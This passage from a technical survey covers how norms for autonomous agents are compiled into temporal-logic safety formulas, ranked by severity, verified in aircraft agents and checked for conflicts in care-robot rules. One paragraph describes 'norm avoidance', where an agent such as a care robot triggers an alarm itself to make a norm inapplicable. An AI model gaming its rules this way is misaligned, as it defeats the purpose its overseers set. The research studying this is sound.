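They also prove that a program can always remove priorities and defeaters, as long as no rule is indirectly stronger than itself. The program adds new atoms to record which rules have lost to stronger ones, without changing any conclusions about the original atoms. The result is still a set of defeasible rules, so turning it into a temporal formula takes another step.

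### From rules to forbidden states

Neufeld and colleagues take that step by brute force. Their algorithm, FindBadStates, receives a set of norms in defeasible deontic logic and a list of the labels a state can have. For every possible set of labels, it gives a theorem prover those labels and the negations of the missing ones as facts, and the prover derives what is obligatory. If the prover derives that p is obligatory but cannot derive p, the algorithm adds the set to a list of bad states.

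Neufeld works through an example with two rules. If a room is empty, electricity ought to be saved, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. There are two labels, *on* and *empty*, and therefore four sets to check:

| Labels | Obligatory | Can the prover derive it? | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | | no |
| empty | save | yes, the lights are off | no |
| on | nothing | | no |
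| on, empty | save | no | yes |

The output is G ¬(on ∧ empty), which no longer mentions saving electricity.

In general, the output is a conjunction with one formula G ¬(…) for each bad state. In the version Neufeld and colleagues print, each formula lists only the labels that are true in the bad state, but it must also negate the labels that are false. Suppose the lights may stay on in an empty room only during an alarm. Then {on, empty} is bad but {on, empty, alarm} is not, and the printed formula would forbid both. The correct formula is G ¬(on ∧ empty ∧ ¬alarm). If a norm simply makes p obligatory and p is the only label, the bad state is the empty set, so the printed formula becomes G ¬true, which no run satisfies.

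With the false labels included, the algorithm guarantees that the formula is true of exactly the runs that violate no norm, provided the norms mention only labels or terms that constitutive norms define from labels. This holds because whether a state violates a norm depends only on its labels, and the algorithm has checked every set of labels. Exceptions, priorities and chains of definitions need no special treatment, since the theorem prover has already handled them.

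Neufeld and colleagues treat every obligation as a maintenance obligation, so the guarantee covers only that kind. To cover an obligation with a deadline, a designer would first have to add a monitor to the model.

*Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that a single query takes linear time, and Neufeld reports that SPINdle, the theorem prover used here, can handle thousands of rules in under three seconds. But the algorithm must process every set of labels, and n labels give 2ⁿ sets, so its running time is exponential. The merchant game described below has 29 labels and therefore more than 500 million sets, which would take about six days at a thousand sets per second. Neufeld suggests keeping only the labels that matter to the norms. The merchant's rules about dangerous areas involve three labels, which leaves eight sets. The algorithm runs once before training and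 again whenever someone changes the rules.

### Describing actions by their effects

FindBadStates checks only states, so under the rule "stop at a red light" it lists every state with a red light as bad, which is the error noted earlier for action norms. It also misses violations of a ban on drinking while driving, because no label shows the drinking.

A further algorithm, ClassifyActions, tries to correct both kinds of error. The designer describes each action by a condition on the labels before it and a condition on the labels after it. Stopping, for example, is a step from "driving" to "not driving". For every set of labels and every action, the algorithm adds the action to the facts and queries the theorem prover again. There are two cases in which it changes the specification:

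- The set was on the list of bad states, but with this action the agent meets every obligation. The algorithm removes the set from the list and requires the action, with G(labels → (before ∧ X after)).
- The set was not on the list, but with this action the agent breaks an obligation. The algorithm forbids the action, with G(labels → ¬(before ∧ X after)).

Neufeld obtains G(driving → ¬(sober ∧ X ¬sober)) for the ban on drinking, so a driver may not go from sober to not sober. The formula for the red light is G(red → (driving ∧ X ¬driving)), which is too strict because a car already waiting at the light is not driving and so violates it. The formula G(red ∧ driving → X ¬driving) would avoid this problem.

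The algorithm is also too strict when several actions would meet the same obligation. As printed, it requires the action it tries first, which rules out the others.

Even without these faults, ClassifyActions could not have the same guarantee as FindBadStates, because the labels before and after a step may not identify the action. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. A step from "swerving" to "not swerving" does not reliably identify sounding the horn, because the other driver may ignore the horn and keep swerving, or may correct course without hearing a horn.

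Neufeld proposes that a reliable description must fit every step the action can produce, and that no two actions may have the same description. The second condition is too weak, because two different descriptions can fit the same step. It should instead require that the description fit no step that another action can produce. If the labels cannot ensure this, the designer can add a label that records the agent's last action, though each extra label doubles the number of sets to check.

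### Whether the results are safety formulas

Neufeld and colleagues say their output belongs to the "safety fragment" of LTL, which they define as the formulas whose only temporal operators are X, G and F. This definition is wrong because F is not a safety operator. For example, G(fall → F call) belongs to their fragment, but no finite run can violate it.

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of a safety formula, which is that it must contain no U once all negations have been pushed inwards to the atoms. This also excludes F, which is defined using U. The negations have to be pushed inwards first because a formula such as ¬G ¬call contains neither U nor F but means F call. Every formula that passes this test is a safety property.

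The mistake does not affect the algorithms. Every formula they produce starts with G and otherwise contains only labels, "and", "or", "not" and X. Pushing negations inwards past X leaves an X, so no F or U can appear. A violation shows either in the bad state itself or one step later. The formulas are therefore safety properties, and a designer can give them to existing tools for safe reinforcement learning, such as a shield, a program that stops a learning agent from taking actions likely to violate a safety formula.

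### The merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the algorithms on a game they designed to show what the approach can and cannot do. In the game, a merchant travels through a forest to a market. The forest is a grid of cells, some of which contain trees or rocks. The merchant can extract wood from a tree or ore from a rock, pick up what it has extracted, and unload its goods. It receives a reward for each extraction and each pickup, and another for delivering its goods to the market. It may not return to a cell immediately after leaving it.

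Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, negotiate by handing over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in this version. A merchant trained without norms over about 8,000 games collects as much as it can and fights the bandits on its way.

The experiment was small, with one map and no randomness in the game. Neufeld and colleagues did not train or shield an agent with the temporal formulas, because the shielding tool was still under development. They picked by hand the best path that satisfied each formula, then compared these paths with those of an agent under a normative supervisor, a program that removes forbidden actions from the agent's options as it plays. The comparison therefore shows which behaviour the formulas allow, but not whether an agent would learn it.

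The environmental rules require the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation. However, the merchant may pick up wood if it isn't carrying any. A default rule makes the merchant environmentally friendly unless something counts against it. Without this rule, the prover could never derive that the merchant meets its obligation, so every state would be bad.

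The designer describes picking up wood as a step from *at_wood* to *at_collected*, a label that is true only between a pickup and the merchant's next move. The algorithms then produce

G(at_wood ∧ has_wood → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected)).

A merchant that already has wood may not pick up more. The permission has become the condition *has_wood*, as it would in a formula compiled by hand. On the best path, the merchant reaches the market with exactly one piece of wood, as it does under the supervisor. It still cuts wood from the other trees and leaves it there, because it gets a reward for each extraction.

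To prevent this, Neufeld and colleagues extended the rules. Extracting wood from a tree now also counts as deforestation, but if the merchant may pick up wood, it may also extract it. As in section 3 of Governatori's privacy act, one permission depends on another. A defeater can't express this, since it establishes nothing on which another rule could depend. Governatori and colleagues also allow explicit permissive rules, and the extension uses rules of this kind. The specification gains a second part:

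G(at_tree ∧ has_wood → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood)).

The merchant now takes wood from one tree and leaves the others standing, which again matches its behavior under the supervisor. This is good evidence that an LTL specification can work even when one permission depends on another, provided that something other than LTL determines the permissions.

The new formula is too broad, however. Suppose the merchant is carrying wood and standing beside a tree, and some wood is lying in the next cell. Walking into that cell is a step from *at_tree* to *at_wood*, which also fits the description of extracting, so the formula forbids it even though the merchant would not be harming any trees. The map has no such cell, so the fault did not affect the path.

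The formulas also omit the reasons behind them. A reader sees only a restriction on steps between labels and would have to consult the original rules to learn that it concerns deforestation. Neufeld counts this as a loss of transparency.

Under the pacifist rules, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas. If it is in one, it has a contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate, and unloading its goods there counts as negotiating.

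FindBadStates lists four bad states: being in danger with no goods, with wood, with ore, and with both. Ruling out all four is equivalent to G ¬at_danger. The only way out of the area around the merchant's home leads through a dangerous area, so a merchant that satisfies this formula can never reach the market. The duty to negotiate has no effect, as is always the case under full compliance.

Neufeld and colleagues then switched to weak compliance by deleting the ban on dangerous areas. This gives

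G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)),

where *empty* means that the merchant has no goods. The best path under this formula leads through both dangerous areas on the map, although the merchant could have avoided the second. The formula also has the same fault as the one for the red light. A merchant who arrives with nothing to hand over breaks it, and so does one who has just handed everything over, unless the label *at_danger* disappears as soon as the bandits leave.

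When every action breaks a norm, the supervisor falls back on the least bad one. Under this supervisor, the merchant behaved as intended. It collected ore near its home, went through the first dangerous area because it had no alternative, and gave the ore to the bandits. It then took the safe route around the second area and collected wood on the way to the market.

Later work by the same group no longer compiles all the norms into one formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) instead train agents with penalties for violations. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), each obligation has its own formula for when the agent violates it, such as F(q ∧ ¬p) for "p is obligatory when q". A permission to omit p when r also holds gets a separate formula,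 F(q ∧ r ∧ ¬p), for when the agent is exempt, so the obligation's condition no longer has to include the exception.

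## Choosing the least serious violation

When the man falls in the bathroom and the agency's rule clashes with the family's, every run from that point on contains a violation. G ¬V is false on all of these runs, so it can't be used to choose between the care robot's options. The designer has to specify which violation is worse.

### Three ways to rank violations

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an unmanned aircraft that is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. A planning program offers three sites and lists the ethical concerns that landing at each might violate. Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. Unlike contrary-to-duty obligations, all these concerns apply from the start.

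| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Highest rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) | 4 | 10 |
| Field with people | people (5), 500-foot rule (2) | 5 | 7 |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) | 4 | 6 |

Under strict priority, the agent first compares the options at the most serious rank and looks at lower ranks only to break ties. Only the field with people involves a violation of rank 5, so the agent rules it out. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but the power lines also involve a violation of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. A weighted sum instead gives each violation a number and adds the numbers for each site. If the ranks serve as weights, the road also has the lowest total.

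If the road is full of traffic and the planner drops it from the list, strict priority selects the power lines, because no violation there is as serious as hitting people. The weighted sum selects the field with people, because the grave violation and the minor one there total 7, while the four lesser violations at the power lines total 10.

Different weights can remove this disagreement. If the weights start at 2 and double with each rank, the total is 30 for the power lines and 36 for the people. If no option can involve more than n violations of the same rank, a weighted sum agrees with strict priority when each weight is n + 1 times the weight of the rank below. A robot that runs indefinitely has no such limit, so whatever the weights, enough minor violations will outweigh a serious one.

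In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues object to weights because, if a robbery typically brings six months in prison and a murder 25 years, adding up the penalties makes one murder equivalent to 50 robberies. Strict priority would instead accept any number of robberies to prevent one murder. It also ignores probabilities. The aircraft's planner lists the concerns that a plan puts at risk but not how likely each violation is, so it ranks near-certain damage to a power line as better than a tiny chance of hitting someone.

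Both methods also require the designer to rank every pair of norms. Gasparini and colleagues use a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. They prefer situation A to situation B if B violates some norm that A complies with, and that norm is more severe than every norm that only A violates.

In one example, a coastguard has a drone, a helicopter and a boat. The drone must monitor an area and must not reveal its location, and one of the three must intercept any intruder. In one situation, the drone intercepts the intruder while the helicopter monitors the area, which violates both of the drone's duties. In another, the drone keeps monitoring and nobody intercepts the intruder, although someone reports it. Without information about severity, neither situation is preferable. Once the designer specifies that failing to intercept is more severe than either of the drone's violations,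 the first situation is better.

To use this order in a model checker, Gasparini and colleagues convert it into levels. A situation has level 1 if no other is preferable to it. Otherwise, its level is one more than the highest level among the situations preferable to it. The levels rank some situations that the partial order did not compare. Without severities, the situation with one violation has level 2 and the one with two violations has level 3, so the levels in effect count violations. With severities, the situation with two violations stays at level 3, while the one with a single violation worsens to level 6 of 15.

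### Comparing a run with its alternatives

Whether a run satisfies "violate as little as possible" depends on which other runs were available. Suppose the aircraft lands among the power lines. Under strict priority, this was the least serious violation available if the road was closed, but not if it was open. If the atoms describe only what the aircraft does, the run can be the same, state by state, in both cases. A temporal formula evaluated on single runs then has the same truth value in both cases, so no such formula can express the requirement.

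A fixed threshold does not have this problem. If V₅ is true in states where the aircraft commits a violation of rank 5, then G ¬V₅ is an ordinary safety property. But it allows the aircraft to choose the power lines even when the road is open. Adding G ¬V₃ would force the aircraft onto the road, but if the road is closed, no landing site satisfies both formulas. A designer who uses thresholds therefore has to know in advance how serious a violation the aircraft will be forced to commit.

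Gasparini and colleagues use severity thresholds to check what is possible. The proposition *mild* is true in situations below a chosen level of severity. The CTL formula E(mild U (goal ∧ mild)) is true if the coastguard can reach its goal without leaving those situations. With this formula, the designer can check whether a milder option exists, but not whether the agent takes it.

Branching-time logic can compare only the continuations in the model. A model of the finished aircraft contains only the landing it chooses, while a model with all three landings doesn't show which one the aircraft would choose. To compare the choice with the alternatives, the designer needs a model that includes all the available landings and identifies the one the aircraft would choose.

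### Filtering actions and pricing violations

An agent can also make the comparison itself while it runs. Learning agents can do this with the normative supervisor that guided the merchant through the forest. As Neufeld describes it, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic. It adds the rule that the agent can perform only one action at a time, so an obligation to perform one action forbids the others. A theorem prover derives which actions comply, and the agent chooses the one it expects to bring the most reward. If no action complies, a "lesser evil" module scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates, and the supervisor offers the agent only the actions with the best score.

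The supervisor needs labels for the current state but no model of how the environment works. But it evaluates one action at a time, so it would let the care robot enter the narrow passage to the occupied bathroom and would select the least serious violation only when the robot had no compliant action left.

In Neufeld's Pac-Man experiment, the agent had two objectives, scoring points and avoiding violations, with penalties for violations coming from this supervisor. The agent learned a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. Neufeld combined the estimates either in a weighted sum or by a form of strict priority. Both methods produced the same best policy, and the size of the penalty didn't matter. The methods don't agree in general, since they choose different landing sites for the aircraft when the road is closed.

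Penalties also lose weight with delay if the agent discounts the future, as learning agents usually do. A penalty t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. If γ is 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same violation now. The agent may therefore avoid a minor violation now even if doing so leads to one more than twice as serious ten steps later, contrary to any ranking of the norms by seriousness.

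A restraining bolt is a separate component that changes a learning agent's rewards according to whether the agent's run satisfies a temporal formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use such bolts to turn norms into penalties. If each norm has its own penalty, the penalties act as weights, and the designer has to make them large enough that no ordinary reward makes a violation worthwhile. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) address conflicts between norms in domains where actions have uncertain results. According to Neufeld, they translate each norm from LTL into an automaton designed for resolving conflicts, but their method covers only prescriptive norms with strict weights, not permissions or counts-as rules.

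In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) directly compared filtering out plans that violate norms with penalising them. Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, whose centre cell is off limits unless a sign turns green. A world model, a neural network that predicts the effects of actions, forecasts where each push will leave the cube. The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, and the planner compares sequences of up to three pushes.

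One agent discards any push that it predicts will break the rule. A second agent adds 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, to a plan's final distance from the goal for each violation, so it breaks the rule whenever this gains more than that distance. A third ignores the rules. Each agent made 400 attempts:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Obeyed the rule about the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
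| Prices violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Filters actions | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Compliance reduced the filtering agent's successes by a third. The agent often failed because an illegal entry into the centre turned the sign red, and the rules required it to stop moving when the sign was red. It also responded to exceptions, entering the centre at 53.5% of opportunities when the sign permitted entry and 7.4% when the rule against entry was in force. Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per action.

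An agent can also get a perfect score by making a norm inapplicable. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. For instance, the care robot could set off the alarm itself so that it is allowed into the bedroom at night. Every ranking of violations puts such a run among the best because it contains no violations. The designer would need another norm against setting off the alarm without cause.

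Alcaraz tested ways of reducing norm avoidance in settings that varied in whether the agent or something else made the norm inapplicable, whether the agent could reach its goal while fully complying, and whether a second goal required it to pass through a state that switched the norm off. Such a second goal gives the agent a legitimate reason to enter that state. The thesis also presents π-NoCCHIO, a learning agent whose advisers represent different stakeholders and argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation. In simulated taxi environments, Alcaraz compared strict priority with a variant called δ-lexicographic selection, recording rewards and violations during training.

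### Ranked norms in a planner

The methods so far take the ranking or the penalties from the designer. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, derive a ranking from the norms themselves. Each rule has the form δ ⇒ γ, "if the agent is going to do δ, it ought to do γ". An action obeys the rule if it is not a case of δ or is a case of γ. The procedure has four steps:

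1. Let R₀ be the set of all the rules.
2. Find the rules whose condition δ the agent cannot carry out while obeying every rule in R₀. These rules form R₁.
3. Apply the same test to R₁ to obtain R₂, and continue until no more rules drop out.
4. The rank of an action is the smallest i for which it obeys every rule in Rᵢ.

In the gentle murder example, R₀ contains "do not murder" and "if you murder, do it gently". An agent cannot murder and obey both rules, so the second rule goes into R₁. The first rule does not, because its condition is always true and the agent can obey both rules by not murdering. The agent can murder and still obey the second rule, which is the only one in R₁, so R₂ is empty. Not murdering obeys both rules and has rank 0. A gentle murder obeys only the second rule and has rank 1, and any other murder has rank 2.

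Claßen and Delgrande then compile these ranks into the planner's description of the world. They add a number that starts at 0 and increases by the rank of each action the agent performs. An ordinary planner that minimises this number will comply with the norms without doing any deontic reasoning. For Chisholm's example, the description must also record whether the man's last action was to tell his neighbours. Claßen and Delgrande prove that this number always equals the total rank, but they report no experiments with a planner.

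The examples suggest that the ranking needs more work. In Chisholm's case, telling the neighbours and then helping has rank 0, telling them and not helping has rank 2, and every course of action that starts without telling them has rank 1. Going to help without telling them therefore ranks the same as staying at home without telling them, although only staying at home breaks the primary duty. The two rank the same because R₁ contains only the rule "if you don't help, don't tell", and both obey it.

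Another example has the rules "do not eat with your hands" and "eat pizza with your hands". Eating pizza by hand has rank 1, so the agent ought to avoid pizza altogether. Claßen and Delgrande notice this and explain that they adapted a method designed for reasoning about what is normal. Their method wrongly treats an exception as a violation, which is the reverse of treating a contrary-to-duty rule as an exception.

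Adding up the ranks causes a third problem. A gentle murder has rank 1 and a brutal one has rank 2, so the planner scores two gentle murders the same as one brutal murder. The four steps establish only the order of these acts, and nothing in the norms supports treating the ranks as quantities.

The method also handles only single actions, and a rule can refer only to the action immediately before or after the one in its condition. A follow-up by Claßen and Delgrande, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, adds a simple notion of intention, so that a rule can also apply to something the agent has committed to doing later.

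### Proving that the agent chooses the best plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verify an agent that chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Their earlier work on unmanned aircraft shows how such a proof works. Its agent is a program, written in a language called Ethan, with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The agent normally uses plans that the designers have already verified against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft. If it has no plan for a situation, or its plans fail, it requests new ones from a planner. The planner marks each plan with the concerns it might violate, and the agent tries the plans in strict order of priority.

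In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head on. The rules require the agent to turn right, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

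The agent turns left. When the other aircraft matches this turn too, the agent returns to base.

To make the choice checkable, Dennis and colleagues store the alternatives in the agent's own state. The agent has beliefs about which plans apply, which ones it has tried, which concerns each plan violates, and which concerns its selected plan violates. One of the formulas they check is

G(B concern(ground) → B others-violate(ground, aircraft)),

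where B means "the agent believes", *ground* stands for a collision with objects on the ground and *aircraft* for a collision with an aircraft. The belief others-violate(L) is true if every plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the list L. The formula therefore means that whenever the agent selects a plan that risks hitting something on the ground, every untried plan risks that or a collision with an aircraft. There is a similar formula for each of the other three concerns.

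The formula compares several plans, but its truth in a state depends only on the beliefs in that state, so it is an invariant and therefore an ordinary safety property. The extra information also solves the problem with the power lines, because the good landing and the bad one are different runs if the agent's state records whether the road was available.

According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), the model checker AJPF tests a property on all actual executions of the agent program. In the head-on scenario, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, so the checker tried every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. All four formulas held, and checking each one took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

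These four formulas don't quite establish that the agent always chooses the best plan. Suppose turning left has failed, and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. This is worse because it adds two violations to the risk of hitting an aircraft. But all four formulas remain true, since returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft, and that concern is in every list. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) therefore overstates the result when it says the agent was verified to choose a violation only if all the other options were worse. Dennis and colleagues mention that further formulas of the same kind can cover the cases these four miss.

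A designer could also use a single formula, G ¬V, where V is true whenever some untried plan ranks strictly above the selected one. The rule for V should not reuse the agent's own code for comparing plans, because a mistake in that code would then go undetected.

Dennis and colleagues call their results preliminary. They wrote the plans for each scenario by hand instead of building a general planner, and they don't know how well the method scales. Some of the beliefs in the program exist only for verification but could, in principle, change how it runs. Dennis and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one context at a time. If two contexts overlap, the rankings for those contexts may not determine which of two concerns matters more.

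### The choice and its outcome

The proof covers the agent's choice but not what happens afterwards. If the planner wrongly reports that a road is empty, the aircraft lands on it and may kill someone, even though every verified formula remains true. In a 2015 talk, Fisher said that verifying such an agent shows "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", but not what the system does.

The robot arm experiment illustrates how much prediction errors can matter. The filtering agent predicted where the cube would end up with an average error of 3.1 centimetres, and in the worst 1% of cases the error exceeded the width of a cell. It obeyed the law in 64.7% of its attempts. An agent with the same laws and planner obeyed it in 93% when given the true positions from the simulator. Waldner and colleagues recovered most of the difference by making the filtering agent treat the cube as slightly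 larger than it was. A four-centimetre margin raised compliance to 88.7%, and the agent also reached its goal more often.

False beliefs also trigger the wrong duties. The rules included a contrary-to-duty obligation to leave the centre cell after entering it illegally. This obligation came into force 129 times for the filtering agent, but in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't in the centre, so the agent had to repair a violation it had not committed. Checking the agent's reasoning would reveal no error in these cases, because the obligation followed correctly from its beliefs.

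### Who decides the ranking

Critics can object that all the ethical judgments are made in choosing the ranking, and that the proof shows only that the agent follows it. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the verified aircraft agent as choosing the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". If the policy ranked property above people, an agent that sacrificed people to save property would pass the same kind of check.

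The aircraft paper shows how easily a ranking can go wrong. Its general list treats damage to the aircraft as more serious than damage to property. But in a scenario where the brakes fail on the runway, damage to airport hardware ranks as more serious than damage to the aircraft. There may be good reasons for the reversal, but the paper presents the second ranking as a refinement of the first. The verification could not reveal the discrepancy because the general list is not part of the program.

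Defining the concerns also involves ethical decisions. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 attempts by the filtering agent under different readings of "stay out of the centre cell". The agent complied in 65.5% of attempts if no part of the cube may cross the cell at any time, and in 97.8% if only the position of the cube's centre at rest counts. An engineer who picks one of these readings makes a decision that the rule's writers probably never considered.

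Dennis and colleagues accept much of the objection. Their agent chooses its actions, but its concerns and their ranking come from outside. They aim to help regulators certify aircraft. A regulator has to trust a human pilot to break the Rules of the Air when this saves lives, but can read an agent's explicit ranking and reject it. The scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. This is a reasonable way to find realistic cases, but it is not enough to settle what the ranking should be.

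Asking more people may not settle which violation is least serious either. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that eliciting values from stakeholders does not guarantee that such a system is correct, and note that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They call for a more systematic account of which properties an ethical agent should have. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, makes the ordering of conflicting moral rules precise by deriving from it formal properties to prove about the agent, but takes the ordering itself as given.

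Still, an agent with a good ranking can fail to follow it, and verification can detect this. The printed program for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, making a collision with a manned aircraft the least serious violation. An agent following this list would drive straight into the manned aircraft, but Dennis and colleagues report that theirs turned left, so the list is presumably a misprint. The model checker would find the error if a designer wrote the formulas by hand from the intended ranking, because turning left avoids the manned aircraft, but would miss it if a program generated the formulas from the reversed list.

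## Rules for a care robot, checked for conflicts and compliance

The norms for a robot usually come from people who do not write temporal formulas, such as lawyers, doctors, ethicists and the robot's future users. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules let these people state norms in a notation close to English that software can still check. The basic form is "when *trigger* then *response* within *time*". Exceptions beginning with "unless" can follow, and each one either cancels the response or replaces it with another. Triggers and responses are events. Conditions refer to measures, which are values the robot can look up, such as whether the user is busy.

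Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use the care robot ALMI as their example. ALMI helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. Three of its rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless | In that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
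| R1 | it is mealtime | inform the user within 10 minutes | the user is occupied | remind the user later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | | |
| R3 | someone is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent | do not call emergency support for 4 minutes |

R2 and R3 are norms with deadlines, and both are safety properties. If each step of a run lasts one minute, R2 becomes

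G(alarm → call ∨ X call ∨ XX call),

and the exception in R3 becomes

G(fall ∧ ¬assents → ¬call ∧ X ¬call ∧ XX ¬call ∧ XXX ¬call ∧ XXXX ¬call).

A violation of R2 shows once the two minutes are over, and a violation of the ban shows as soon as the robot calls.

R1 sets no time limit for the later reminder. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) treats a missing limit as zero, so the robot must respond at once and R1 is also a safety property. If the missing limit meant "at some point", this part of R1 would be a liveness property.

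The writer of a prohibition rarely wants a time limit of zero. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) contains a rule for a network of medical sensors worn by a patient. When the patient's consent changes to partial monitoring, the network must not track vital signs outdoors. The rule has no time limit, so on Feng and colleagues' reading it forbids tracking only at the instant the change takes effect.

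### A smoke alarm after a fall

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not agree to a call. R3 then forbids the robot from calling until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, and the robot can't obey both rules. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the call is due by minute 5, so the robot can call after the ban ends. The rules conflict if the alarm sounds before minute 2, or at exactly minute 2 if the time windows include their end points, as they do in Feng and colleagues' definitions.

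Calinescu and colleagues give different figures in their prose, where the ban lasts three minutes and a conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. These figures are inconsistent with the printed rules and with each other. With a three-minute ban, the alarm would have to sound by minute 1 for a conflict to arise.

The revised rule, R3', shortens the ban to one minute. An alarm after the fall then causes no conflict, because the call is never due before minute 2. But the order of events matters. In every case in the table, the user refuses help and the robot has not called before the second event.

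| Fall | Alarm | Call due by | Ban under R3 | Ban under R3' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minute 0 | minute 1 | minute 3 | until 4, clash | until 1, no clash |
| minute 0 | minute 3 | minute 5 | until 4, no clash | until 1, no clash |
| minute 1.5 | minute 0 | minute 2 | until 5.5, clash | until 2.5, clash |

In the last row, R3' still leaves the robot unable to comply. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm always avoids this situation, but R2 allows it to wait.

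### The person who cannot answer

R3's second fault is that an unconscious person can't assent, so the exception applies and the robot must not call. Calinescu and colleagues describe the rules as over-restrictive because they rule out something the robot is supposed to do. They add that no feasible sequence of events has the robot calling emergency services for an unresponsive person on the floor. That claim is too strong for the rule as printed, since the ban ends after four minutes and the robot may call at minute 5. However, the rules still forbid the robot from calling promptly and never require it to call later.

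R3' limits the exception to cases where the person does not assent *and* is responsive. If the person is unresponsive, the main part of the rule applies and the robot must call within four minutes. This fixes the fault, but the robot must now be able to find out whether the person is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Feng and colleagues evaluate a rule's conditions at the moment of the trigger. So if the user refuses help and loses consciousness a minute later, R3' requires no call unless the robot detects a person on the floor again. But if the user keeps refusing and its sensor reports someone on the floor every minute, each report starts a new one-minute ban, and the clash with the smoke alarm returns.

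Calinescu and colleagues let a smoke alarm take priority over the ban when they describe how the robot would enforce R3'. This priority would resolve all the remaining conflicts, but it is missing from the printed rules. Unlike defeasible logic, SLEEC has no way to rank one rule above another, so the designer would have to write "and there is no smoke alarm" into the exception.

### Five faults in a set of rules

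Feng and colleagues define conflicts, over-restrictiveness and related faults in terms of traces, which are finite sequences of events and measures with the times at which they occur. If we call a trace compliant when it obeys every rule in the set, the definitions are:

| Fault | Definition |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No compliant trace triggers the rule |
| Situational conflict | Some history triggers the rule without having broken any rule yet, but has no compliant continuation |
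| Over-restrictiveness | No compliant trace contains a certain desired behaviour |
| Insufficiency | Some compliant trace contains a certain undesired behaviour |
| Redundancy | Every trace that obeys the other rules also obeys this one |

R2 and R3 are in situational conflict but not vacuous conflict, since most falls and most alarms cause no difficulty. Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restrictiveness with a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay with the user for half an hour.

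One example of redundancy concerns a robot that opens curtains on request. The first rule requires it to open them within 30 minutes unless the user is underdressed. The second requires it to signal that it will open them, with the same exception, and the third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The first rule is redundant because it adds nothing to the other two, but it would not be redundant if the 20-minute limit were 40 minutes.

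The first curtain rule is also not enough to protect the user's privacy. When the user is underdressed, it neither requires nor forbids the robot to open the curtains.

The checks for the two kinds of conflict and for over-restrictiveness test whether some good behaviour remains possible. A rule set passes if a compliant trace of the right kind exists, or, for situational conflicts, if every history that triggers the rule and has broken no rule so far has a compliant continuation. The check for insufficiency tests whether *all* compliant traces avoid something bad. If they do, any robot that obeys the rules avoids it too. The results of the other three checks don't carry over to a particular robot. For example, a robot that obeys the rules may always leave a fallen user after five minutes, even though the rules allow it to stay for half an hour. To find out whether the robot can stay that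 long, a designer needs a formula about the robot that contains an E.

### Checking rules in pairs and all together

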